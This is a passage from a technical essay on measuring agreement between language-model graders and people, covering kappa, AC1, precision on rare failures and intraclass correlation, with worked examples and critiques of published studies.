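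The gap between phi and kappa is a weak signal of a difference in pass rates, however. In the table of 100 answers, the pass rates are 10 points apart, but phi and kappa differ by only 0.016 (0.545 against 0.529). The gap is also small in real data. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark 2,793 rubric criteria on reports by AI research agents. The two graders disagreed on 600 criteria, and Gemini marked 452 of these as met, so its rate of "met" verdicts was 11 points higher. Kappa was 0.532, and the published counts imply a phi of about 0.548. A reader would learn more from the two rates, which also show which grader is more lenient.

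For panels, the checklist in *Agreement Metrics* treats average pairwise phi as interchangeable with Fleiss' kappa and alpha. This holds only if all the graders say yes at the same rate, as Rao and Callison-Burch state in their derivation. If each grader in the ten-item example dissents once, A and B by saying no and C by saying yes, they say yes to 5, 5 and 7 items respectively. Average phi is then 0.64, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.59.

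### What 24 papers reported

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on language-model graders to see which statistics the papers used. Eleven mainly concern graded scores, seven concern choices between two answers, three concern yes-or-no verdicts, two concern panels, and one covers several kinds of data. Fourteen date from 2023 and none from 2026, so the audit may not describe current practice.

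The audit gives little evidence that papers commonly report redundant coefficients. The papers that report several correlations together compute them on graded scores, where the correlations can differ. CheckEval, for example, uses yes-or-no questions but adds up the answers before computing correlations. The result about the five coefficients is still a useful warning for rubric grading, which usually produces yes-or-no verdicts.

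A stronger finding from the audit is that papers sometimes exclude ties, refusals and unusable outputs, sometimes merge them into another verdict, and almost never explain the choice. RAGAS, a tool for grading answers based on retrieved documents, mentions insufficient information in its prompts but does not report it as a separate outcome.

### Three ways to treat "cannot assess"

A rubric prompt may allow a third verdict for answers with too little information. The grading software in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* has a "cannot assess" verdict, with a prompt instruction to use it rarely. The table below, from *Agreement Metrics*, uses invented data to compare a grader with a person on 100 items.

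| | Grader: met | Grader: unmet | Grader: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Person: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Person: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are three common ways to compute agreement from such a table, and each answers a different question.

| Treatment | Question it answers | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | When both reach a verdict, do they agree? | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
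| Count as unmet | Do they agree on which answers earn a "met"? | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third verdict | Do they also agree on what is impossible to judge? | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Dropping items suits an evaluation where a person will judge whatever the grader declines to. The result describes only the 70 items on which both reached a verdict, so a grader could raise its kappa by abstaining on difficult items. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting the share of items covered alongside the agreement. A kappa of 0.7 with 5% abstentions is not comparable to the same kappa with 40% abstentions.

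Counting abstentions as "unmet" fits a scoring rule that gives credit only for what an answer demonstrates. But it hides the difference between a failure and a lack of evidence, and it can wrongly favor an answer when the criterion describes a mistake. If the criterion is "recommends a dangerous dose", "unmet" means the answer avoided that mistake, so recoding "cannot assess" as "unmet" treats the answer as safe when the graders couldn't tell.

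Keeping the third verdict preserves the most information. As with ties, plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. An evaluator who considers a disagreement between "met" and "unmet" worse than one between "met" and "cannot assess" needs a weighted kappa, which a later section explains. The five correlations also no longer match, because with three values the ranks usually aren't a simple rescaling of the scores.

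The three kappas are close together here, but the choice can matter much more, as it did for ties in the previous section.

### Missing verdicts

A verdict can also be missing because a request failed or the output was unreadable. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of verdicts on every item, so the usual remedy is to delete incomplete items. Alpha can use any item that has at least two verdicts.

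Zapf and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations with 100 items, deleting verdicts at random. With 10% of the verdicts missing, both coefficients were accurate. With half missing, Fleiss' kappa was too low by about a quarter on average, while alpha was off by less than 1%. Much of kappa's error probably comes from how few items remain. With five graders and half of all verdicts missing, only about 3 items in 100 still have all five verdicts.

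Panels of language models seldom lose that many verdicts. Han and Kim could not read 27 of 129,770 outputs, or 0.02%, and at that rate the choice of coefficient makes no practical difference. Refusals are a bigger concern because graders tend to refuse particular kinds of content. In the simulations, verdicts went missing at random, and alpha does not correct for cases where they don't. With only two graders, alpha also drops incomplete items.

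### Pooling criteria or averaging them

A rubric has many criteria, so an evaluator must also decide how to combine them. The evaluator can pool all the verdicts and compute a single kappa, compute kappa for each criterion and average the results, or turn each answer's verdicts into one overall pass or fail and measure agreement on that.

Pooling can make a panel look much better than it is. Suppose two graders mark criteria at random, each marking the first criterion as met 90% of the time and the second 10%. Like the random graders in the first section, they agree on 82% of items for each criterion, so both kappas are 0. Pooling the verdicts brings the overall rate of "met" to 50%, which lowers chance agreement to 50%. The pooled kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. It is above 0 only because both graders mark the first criterion as met more often than the second, which they can do without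 reading any answers.

Rao and Callison-Burch give a similar example, with an easy criterion (kappa 0.9, met on 80% of items) and a hard one (kappa 0.2, met on 5%). The average kappa is 0.55. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85 and explain that the easy criterion dominates. The pooled kappa is 0.89 if both graders have the same rates. The two criteria contribute the same number of verdicts, and most of the increase over the average comes from the difference in how often the criteria are met.

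The effect is smaller in the *Autorubric* data on chemistry exams, where Gemini 3 Flash and human graders marked the same 27 criteria. The pooled kappa was 0.59, and the 27 separate kappas average 0.52. The separate values are more useful for improving the rubric because they range from −0.39 to 0.93. The lowest was for a criterion that gave credit for a partial explanation, where the model matched the human graders on only 5 of 32 answers.

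Agreement on the overall pass or fail can be higher or lower than agreement on the criteria. If an answer must meet every criterion to pass, a dispute over one criterion can make the graders disagree on the overall result. But if both graders fail the answer on some other criterion, they still agree that it fails overall.

Evaluators who care about how serious errors are should also check agreement on the most important criteria. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded research reports, Rao and Callison-Burch found kappas of 0.48 on optional details, 0.57 on supporting points and 0.53 on core findings. Agreement was therefore not highest on core findings, where errors lose the most points. On the core findings in reports from Gemini DeepResearch, the highest-scoring of the three systems, kappa was only 0.31.

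### Confidence intervals from whole items

An agreement coefficient from a small sample can be far from the value that more data would give. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw N items at random from the N items in the sample, with replacement, keeping all the verdicts on each item together.
2. Compute the coefficient on the new sample.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
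4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the ten-item example, the 95% interval runs from below 0.1 to 1, so the example illustrates the formula but gives almost no information about the graders. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the margin of error would be about 0.04.

The older formula-based interval for Fleiss' kappa is unreliable because its standard error is valid only when the true kappa is zero. Zapf and colleagues found that this interval was too narrow in most of their 81 simulated settings, while the bootstrap interval contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time. They also tested a bootstrap that Krippendorff had proposed for alpha, which resamples pairs of verdicts instead of whole items. With 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time, so it is worth checking which method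 a software package uses.

In rubric grading, a bootstrap should usually resample whole answers, each with all its criteria. A grader that misreads an answer may get several criteria wrong at once, so the verdicts on that answer are not independent. If each answer has 14 criteria and disagreements within an answer have a correlation of just 0.1, the correct margin of error is about 1.5 times the one from resampling single criteria. Sometimes the unit should be larger than an answer. The 39,698 combinations in *SLR-Eval* come from only 58 design proposals, each reviewed by 23 agents, so a bootstrap there should resample proposals.

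The same method works for changes in agreement. To compare two versions of a rubric, Han and Kim resampled source articles or conversations and recomputed both alphas on each new sample. For the news summaries, the 0.069 increase in alpha had an interval from 0.046 to 0.092. The change in agreement with experts was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so that agreement could have improved or declined slightly.

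Resampling items does not account for the choice of graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) states that its bootstrap interval applies only to the nine models on its panel and the dataset it used. An evaluator who replaces one of the graders would have to measure agreement again with the new panel.

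## When almost every answer gets the same verdict

Safety evaluations often look for rare failures. On such data, kappa can be zero or negative even when the graders nearly always agree. Suppose three graders check ten answers for dangerous advice. All three say no on seven answers, and only one grader says yes on each of the remaining three answers.

As in the previous section's panel, seven answers are unanimous and three are split 2–1, so observed agreement is again 0.80. But only 3 of the 30 verdicts are yes, so chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and:

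Fleiss' kappa = (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = −0.11

The previous panel had a kappa of 0.59. Statisticians disagree about whether −0.11 reflects a fault in the coefficient or fairly describes the graders.

### The two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two situations in which kappa behaves unexpectedly. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with two graders and 100 items.

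| Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The top two rows show the prevalence paradox. Agreement is 85% in both, but kappa drops by more than half when most verdicts are yes, because chance agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.78.

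The bottom two rows show the bias paradox, in which kappa is higher when the graders differ more in how often they say yes. Graders A and B mark 60% and 70% of items as yes in the third row, and 60% and 30% in the fourth, where kappa is higher. When one grader marks most items yes and the other marks most no, they agree less often by chance, so the same 60% agreement is further above chance. This explains about half of the increase in kappa. The rest comes from the verdicts being more evenly balanced overall, since two graders that both marked 45% of items as yes would have a kappa of 0.19 with the same 60% agreement. Fleiss' kappa pools the graders' rates, so it is also 0.19 for the fourth row.

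If one grader gives every answer the same verdict and the other doesn't, kappa is exactly 0, as in the earlier RewardBench example. This happened in some samples in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the published kappa is 0.00 for both. The second zero can't be right, because with perfect agreement kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one score and undefined (0 ÷ 0) if they used only one.

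### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed the AC1 coefficient to avoid these low values. Gwet's 2008 paper, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a grader who knows the answer gives the correct verdict and one who doesn't flips a fair coin. Two graders can then agree by chance only on items where at least one guesses, and on those items they agree half the time.

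Nobody can observe how often graders guess. Gwet approximates the share of items with a guess by 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled rate of yes verdicts. This is 1 when the verdicts are evenly split and approaches 0 as one verdict takes over. Chance agreement is half of it:

AC1 = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e), with p_e = 2p(1 − p)

For the ten answers above, p_e = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) ÷ 0.82 = 0.76. For the balanced panel in the previous section, p_e = 2 × 17/30 × 13/30 = 0.491, so AC1 is 0.61, which is close to the panel's kappa of 0.59. With q categories, chance agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by q − 1.

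AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scores by giving partial credit for near misses. *PrivDev* (2026), a study of privacy labels for software, uses quadratic weights:

weight = 1 − (distance between the two scores ÷ largest possible distance)²

With quadratic weights on a four-point scale, scores one step apart get a credit of 0.89, two steps 0.56 and three steps 0. With linear weights, the credits are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. AC2's observed agreement is the average credit. Its chance agreement is AC1's chance agreement multiplied by the sum of all q × q weights and divided by q, where q is the number of possible scores. If only identical scores get credit, AC2 equals AC1.

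### What "chance" means in each coefficient

The coefficients share one formula and differ mainly in the chance term. The G-index in the table below is an older coefficient, also called the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. "Rare" refers to the ten answers above and "balanced" to the panel in the previous section.

| Coefficient | How graders would agree by chance | Chance agreement, rare | Value, rare | Value, balanced |
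|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | All ignore the items but keep the pooled rate of yes | 0.82 | −0.11 | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, drawing verdicts without replacement | 0.81 | −0.07 | 0.61 |
| AC1 | Graders flip a coin on some items and know the rest | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| G-index | Graders flip a coin on every item | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Cohen's kappa resembles Fleiss' kappa but calculates chance agreement from each grader's own verdict rates instead of pooling them. Each of these chance terms comes from a model of how graders would assign verdicts, not from a measurement, so replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated (*Multi-Label Agreement*, 2026).

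### Is kappa distorted, or is it right?

Gwet argues against kappa using an example in which two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both raters call 118 people positive, and they disagree on the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, yet kappa is slightly below zero, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet argues that kappa treats every verdict as one that could match by chance, although good graders agree mostly because they know the answer. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, adds that kappa's chance term is a real probability of agreement only if the graders' verdicts are unrelated, which is not true of competent graders.

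Gwet also simulated graders who guess on 5% of items, using data in which 95% of items are positive. Kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the "true" reliability, and AC1 was within 1% of it.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that this "true" value comes from the same guessing model as AC1, so AC1 was bound to do well. They also object that AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two unrelated graders with the same rates *disagree*. In the table above, AC1's chance term of 0.18 is 1 minus the 0.82 used in Fleiss' kappa. As one verdict becomes more common, agreement becomes easier to reach by chance, but AC1 gives the same observed agreement a higher score.

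AC1 can therefore be high even when graders' verdicts don't depend on the answers. The random graders in the first section, who each passed 90% of answers, have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78. Vach and Gerke also show that two graders who each pass 90% must agree on at least 80% of items, and that this worst case has a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. The panel of three above has the same values and is also a worst case, since three yes verdicts produce the least agreement when each falls on a different answer.

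Gwet's own example has the same weakness. One rater calls two people negative and the other calls five negative, but they never choose the same person, so the data contain no evidence that either rater can recognise a negative case. Helena Kraemer and colleagues made a related defence of kappa in 2002, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes. They argued that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike.

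Each side is partly right, as a calculation with Gwet's guessing model shows. Suppose two graders make independent errors and each guesses on 5% of items, so each is right 97.5% of the time.

| Share of answers that are real failures | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of one grader's flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 97.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 67% |
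| 0.1% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.95 | 4% |

The graders are equally accurate in every row, so Gwet is right that a low kappa does not prove they are bad. Their kappa values are also not comparable between datasets with different failure rates. But as failures become rare, the graders' flags become almost worthless, and kappa falls while AC1 rises. Kappa is therefore more useful to an evaluator who wants to find failures. AC1 adds little here because it nearly equals observed agreement when one verdict dominates.

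A low kappa from a small sample is also weak evidence. If the ten answers above contain no dangerous advice, the three yes verdicts are false alarms, and the data can't show whether the graders would detect a real failure.

Verbal labels make AC1 easier to misread. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events and objects in video, chose AC1 because its checkers marked most items as acceptable. It then used Landis and Koch's labels to describe the overall AC1 of 0.879 as "substantial to near-perfect". Vach and Gerke warn against using these labels for AC1, since they were meant for kappa. Two graders who each accept 95% of items at random would have an AC1 of 0.895, which falls in the "almost perfect" range.

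### Choosing a judge for legal search

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared agreement coefficients at Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. They wanted a language model to evaluate systems that retrieve legal documents and write answers from them. Their data came from 117 anonymised queries, some from practising attorneys and librarians. Six models and human raters scored the relevance of retrieved passages from 1 to 4.

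| Judge | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2, linear | AC2, quadratic | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40% | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 30% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

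Pradhan and colleagues conclude that alpha can mislead on skewed scores. They recommend AC2 for measuring agreement, and rank correlations such as Spearman's for checking whether a judge puts documents in the right order.

The table gives little support for preferring AC2 to alpha. GPT-4o ranks first on every coefficient, and alpha and AC2 rank the other judges in nearly the same order. Alpha is below the quadratic AC2 for all six judges, as expected on skewed data, but above the linear AC2 for five of them. The choice of weights therefore matters at least as much as the choice of coefficient, and the paper does not state which distances its alpha used. It reports skewness for other scores, such as hallucination and readability, but not for the relevance ratings in this comparison. It also omits confidence intervals and the number of human raters.

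The paper's appendix attributes AC2's stability to its denominator, which it gives as 1 minus the sum of the squared category rates. But that is the denominator of Fleiss' kappa, and it shrinks when scores are skewed.

The case for rank correlations is stronger. Llama 2 70B matched the human score only 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve if the four scores were equally common, but it had the second-highest Spearman correlation. It probably scored consistently too high or too low, like some of Sunkavalli's essay graders, so it could rank documents by relevance but not apply a fixed threshold.

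To compare two retrieval systems, the researchers had GPT-4o score both on all 117 queries. They tested the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test for graded scores, and corrected for multiple tests. One system scored better on relevance, completeness and correctness, and the other on readability and avoiding unsupported claims.

### Measuring the rare verdict directly

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy for the paradoxes was to report agreement separately for each verdict. For two graders, with a items that both flag and b + c items that only one flags:

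agreement on yes = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

This is the probability that one grader's verdict is yes given that the other's is. In the panel of three, each of the three yes verdicts can be compared with two other verdicts on the same answer, and all six of those are no. Agreement on yes is therefore 0, while agreement on no is 48 ÷ 54 = 0.89, which explains the low kappa without any theory of chance. The balanced panel scores 0.82 on yes and 0.77 on no.

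Even this measure needs enough failures. MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, and monitors their output with automated evaluators that each check for one kind of failure, such as a mishandled crisis or a mathematical error. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced false alarms in 21 of these evaluators. The revised evaluators flagged a median of one case (0.04%) in a 2,482-case benchmark.

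Suppose two graders each flag only one of these 2,482 cases. Kappa is 1 if they flag the same case but just below 0 if they flag different cases, even though they would still agree on 99.9% of the benchmark. AC1 is at least 0.999 either way.

Precision and recall are more useful measures of validity here. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Rohlfs and colleagues checked the flags and found that precision rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) before the changes to 48.9% (43 of 88) afterwards. The comparison is approximate because the first check relied partly on fixed rules and the second was fully manual, but the improvement is far too large to be explained by this difference in method.

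Precision varied widely by type of failure. All 30 flags for truncated or malformed answers were correct, and all 20 for incomplete answers were false alarms. (A table caption in the paper calls those 20 correct, but that would make at least 50 correct flags, more than the total of 43.) The other 18 evaluators, including those for student safety, produced 38 flags, of which 13 were correct. Precision is therefore worth reporting for each type, especially when a cut-off sentence and a missed sign of self-harm count equally in the total.

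Recall is harder to measure because it requires finding the failures that nobody flagged. If one answer in 2,000 is a failure, a random sample of 1,000 answers will contain no failures about 60% of the time. Estimating recall to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 failures, which at this rate means labelling about 200,000 answers. MagicSchool tried random samples of real conversations, but the samples contained too few failures to be useful.

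The company therefore built a second test set of 570 severe failures, written for the purpose and checked by people. The revised evaluators caught all of them. But some evaluators were tested on only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true recall as low as 73.5%.

High recall on obvious failures is also weak evidence of high recall on subtle ones. Most of the original evaluators already caught every severe case, yet they made only 24 correct flags on the benchmark, compared with 43 for the revised ones. Unless the first check wrongly dismissed some flags, the original evaluators missed at least 19 of the failures that the revised ones found. The revised system can still miss borderline failures, because many of its evaluators flag an answer only if up to five repeated runs all fail it. If each run catches a borderline failure 80% of the time and the runs are independent,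 all five will catch it only 33% of the time.

MagicSchool accepted that risk because analysts review the flags later and a separate system handles urgent cases. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead uses evaluators designed to minimise how often they pass an unsafe answer as safe, even though unsafe answers are rare.

A test set enriched with failures can measure recall, but its precision and kappa do not apply to ordinary use. The two graders who are right 97.5% of the time have a kappa of 0.90 on a set that is half failures and 0.04 where one answer in 1,000 is a failure. To predict precision in use, an evaluator can combine recall from the enriched set with the false-alarm rate on ordinary answers:

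precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

With a prevalence of 0.1% and perfect recall, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a precision of only 9%. To reach 50% precision, the grader would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,000 acceptable answers.

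## Numeric scores and the intraclass correlation

Graders often give numeric scores, such as 7 out of 10, instead of verdicts. The usual agreement coefficient for these scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Unlike plain kappa, it treats 7 versus 8 as a small disagreement, and some versions also count a constant offset between graders as disagreement.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the ICC to test whether language models agree better with people on some grading scales than on others. Agreement was highest on a scale from 0 to 5. How much that result means depends on which ICC they used and the data they calculated it from.

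### Items, graders and residual

The ICC is a share of variance, the usual measure of how spread out scores are. Each score in an item-by-grader table is the sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + item effect + grader effect + residual

The item effect is how far an answer lies above or below the average answer, and the grader effect is the grader's leniency or harshness. The residual is whatever remains, such as random scatter or one grader's particular dislike of one answer. Each effect has a variance, and there are two ways to form the share:

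absolute agreement = item variance ÷ (item variance + grader variance + residual variance)

consistency = item variance ÷ (item variance + residual variance)

Absolute agreement is high only if graders give nearly the same marks. Consistency leaves out differences in leniency. Suppose two graders mark four answers:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
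| Grader B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

B always gives 2 points more than A, so there is no residual and consistency is 1.00. Absolute agreement requires estimates of the variances, which come from quantities called mean squares. With n items and k graders:

- MS_I, for items, is k times the sum of squared distances between the item means and the overall mean, divided by n − 1. Here it is 2 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) ÷ 3 = 13.33.
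- MS_G, for graders, is n times the sum of squared distances between the grader means and the overall mean, divided by k − 1. Here it is 4 × (1 + 1) ÷ 1 = 8.
- MS_E, for the residual, is the sum of squared residuals divided by (n − 1)(k − 1). Here it is 0.

The item variance is (MS_I − MS_E) ÷ k = 6.67 and the grader variance is (MS_G − MS_E) ÷ n = 2. Absolute agreement is therefore 6.67 ÷ 8.67 = 0.77.

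Squaring makes large disagreements count for more: one residual of 4 points weighs as much as sixteen of 1 point. This is a form of severity weighting, but it may not match what matters in practice. A disagreement between 1 and 3 counts the same as one between 5 and 7, even if the pass mark is 6. (Quadratic weighted kappa, which a later section covers, uses the same squared distances and usually gives nearly the same value as absolute agreement.)

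### Six versions

Shrout and Fleiss gave each version a two-part name. The first part is a number for the design, and the second shows whether the coefficient describes one grader's score (1) or the mean of k graders' scores (k).

| Design | One grader | Mean of k graders | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different graders for different items | ICC(1,1) = (MS_I − MS_W) ÷ [MS_I + (k − 1)MS_W] | ICC(1,k) = (MS_I − MS_W) ÷ MS_I | 0.74 and 0.85 |
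| Same graders for all items, absolute agreement | ICC(2,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) ÷ [MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + k(MS_G − MS_E) ÷ n] | ICC(2,k) = (MS_I − MS_E) ÷ [MS_I + (MS_G − MS_E) ÷ n] | 0.77 and 0.87 |
| Same graders for all items, consistency | ICC(3,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) ÷ [MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E] | ICC(3,k) = (MS_I − MS_E) ÷ MS_I | 1.00 and 1.00 |

MS_W, the mean square within items, is the sum of squared distances between each score and its item's mean, divided by n(k − 1). In the example it is 2. MS_W includes both grader leniency and the residual, because the one-way model behind ICC(1,1) has no separate term for graders.

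The first row suits crowdsourced ratings. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* used it because not every listener heard every recording. Similarly, in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had three of four people rate each of 60 interpretations of interview excerpts. They reported ICC(3,k) values of 0.744 to 0.782 and said they chose this form because the raters varied. But ICC(3,k) assumes the same graders throughout, so ICC(1,k) would have been the right choice. If each column in their table mixed ratings from different people, subtracting the column averages would not have removed any individual's leniency.

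Textbooks usually recommend ICC(2,1) when the graders are a sample from a larger population, and ICC(3,1) when they are the only graders of interest. This advice combines two separate decisions: whether the graders are a sample, and whether they need to agree absolutely or only be consistent. An evaluator with three fixed graders may still need them to give the same marks. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, prefer the names ICC(A,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency. They recommend calculating all three single-grader versions. If the values are nearly equal, the graders do not differ systematically. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the graders do differ systematically, and both values are worth reporting.

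Many papers don't say which version of the ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients, counts ten possible ways to calculate it. Of the studies it reviewed that used the ICC, none correctly stated which calculation they had chosen.

### When a constant offset matters

With a pass mark of 6, grader A passes two of the four answers and B passes three. An evaluator who applies a threshold therefore needs absolute agreement. The offset doesn't matter for ranking, because A and B put the answers in the same order.

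However, a ranking is reliable only if the same grader scores every item. If B scores item 2 and A scores item 3, both items get a 6, even though both graders consider item 3 better.

Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, used both versions. Three instructors and four language models graded 1,200 answers from a university exam on Linux commands. The researchers treated the instructors as a sample of possible instructors, so they measured agreement among them with ICC(2,1), which was 0.949. They compared each model with the instructors' consensus using ICC(3,1), because the models were the specific systems under test. They argue that adding a fixed number of points can correct a constant offset, but that there is no similarly simple correction for a model that ranks students in the wrong order.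 Gemini 3.0 Pro, when given the grading rubric, had the highest ICC(3,1), at 0.888.

This argument holds only if someone makes the correction. GLM 5 without the rubric had a consistency of 0.793, but it gave exams an average grade of 4.61 out of 10, compared with the instructors' 5.41. It would have failed 52.9% of the students, while the instructors failed 42.5% on average. The ICC alone would not show this difference, but Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues also report each model's bias.

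Correcting the average may not be enough either. GPT 5.2 with the rubric gave an average grade of 5.40, almost exactly the instructors' average, but failed only 37.9% of students. An evaluator who cares about passes should also compare the pass/fail decisions.

The values 0.949 and 0.888 are not quite comparable. Differences in leniency lower the first but not the second. The second also compares a model with a consensus of three instructors, which is steadier than any one of them. Both factors favour the model, so the gap between Gemini and a fourth instructor may be larger than 0.06.

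### Agreement on three grading scales

Li and colleagues took 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The tasks were to rate the similarity of two sentences, the toxicity of a text, the quality of a moral decision, the truthfulness of an answer, and the quality of chatbot replies and of summaries. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored all 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and could give fractional scores on every scale. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart.

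To compare people with models, the researchers averaged the twelve students' scores and the six models' scores separately for each item. They then calculated ICC(A,1), the same as ICC(2,1), on the two columns of averages.

| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

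Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ICC unchanged, so a longer scale does not automatically raise or lower it. The shortest scale was also no coarser than the others, because graders could use fractions. Any real difference in ICC between the scales must come from how people and models used the numbers.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these values. With 150 independent items, an ICC of 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly 0.05. Differences between scales have smaller margins of error because the scales share the same items, but testing them would require a paired bootstrap, like the one described earlier for two versions of a rubric.

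The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is only 0.013 and may well be noise. Agreement with people was higher on 0–5 than on 0–100 for three of the six models, tied for one and lower for two. The evidence against 0–10 is stronger. That scale had the lowest agreement for five of the six models and on five of the six benchmarks, though it had the highest on the remaining benchmark, MT-Bench.

Li and colleagues also repeated the test with two models at four temperatures and concluded that temperature matters little. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, which is wider than the gap between the best and worst scales in the table. Several runs per scale would make the comparison firmer. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o, with extended reasoning switched off. It therefore gives good reason to test a scale before using it, but only weak support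 for always choosing 0–5.

The ICC of 0.853 describes the average of six models, so someone who plans to use a single model should not expect to match it. On the 0–5 scale, single models' agreement with the students' average ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

### Averaging several graders

Averaging keeps the differences between items but divides the grader and residual variance by the number of graders. The reliability of the mean of k graders is therefore:

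ICC of the mean = k × ICC ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates in Korean language and literature graded 30 essays, six written by students and 24 by language models. For organisation scores, the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.621 for a single grader and 3 × 0.621 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.621) = 0.831 for the mean of all three. Adding three similar graders would raise it only to about 0.91.

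For natural Korean phrasing, agreement was only 0.091 for one reader and 0.231 for the mean of three. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 40 readers. The readers may not have agreed on what "natural" means, since one gave every model a higher average than the students and another gave every model a lower one. Averaging their marks hides this disagreement, and a clearer rubric might help more than extra readers.

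With enough graders, the averaged version of the ICC approaches 1 almost regardless of how well they agree. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the completeness of six items. The single-grader ICC(2,1) was 0.51, while the averaged ICC(3,k) was 1.00 after rounding. The averaged version is appropriate if the final score averages the ratings of that many graders. An evaluator who tests a panel of three but then uses one grader should report the single version.

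Papers do not always make clear whether a reliability applies to a single grader or to the average of several. Li and colleagues report 0.957 for the twelve students and 0.944 for the six models on the 0–5 scale, without specifying which kind they mean. Their subgroup values suggest that these are reliabilities of averages. Reliability was 0.904 for the six men and 0.933 for the six women, both lower than for the whole group. If 0.957 is the reliability of the mean of twelve people, the Spearman–Brown formula implies 0.92 for the mean of six, which lies between the men's and women's values.

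It also implies 0.65 for one student, compared with 0.74 for one model. The models therefore agreed with one another more closely than the students did. The student panel looks more reliable only because it had twice as many members.

### Repeated runs and different experts

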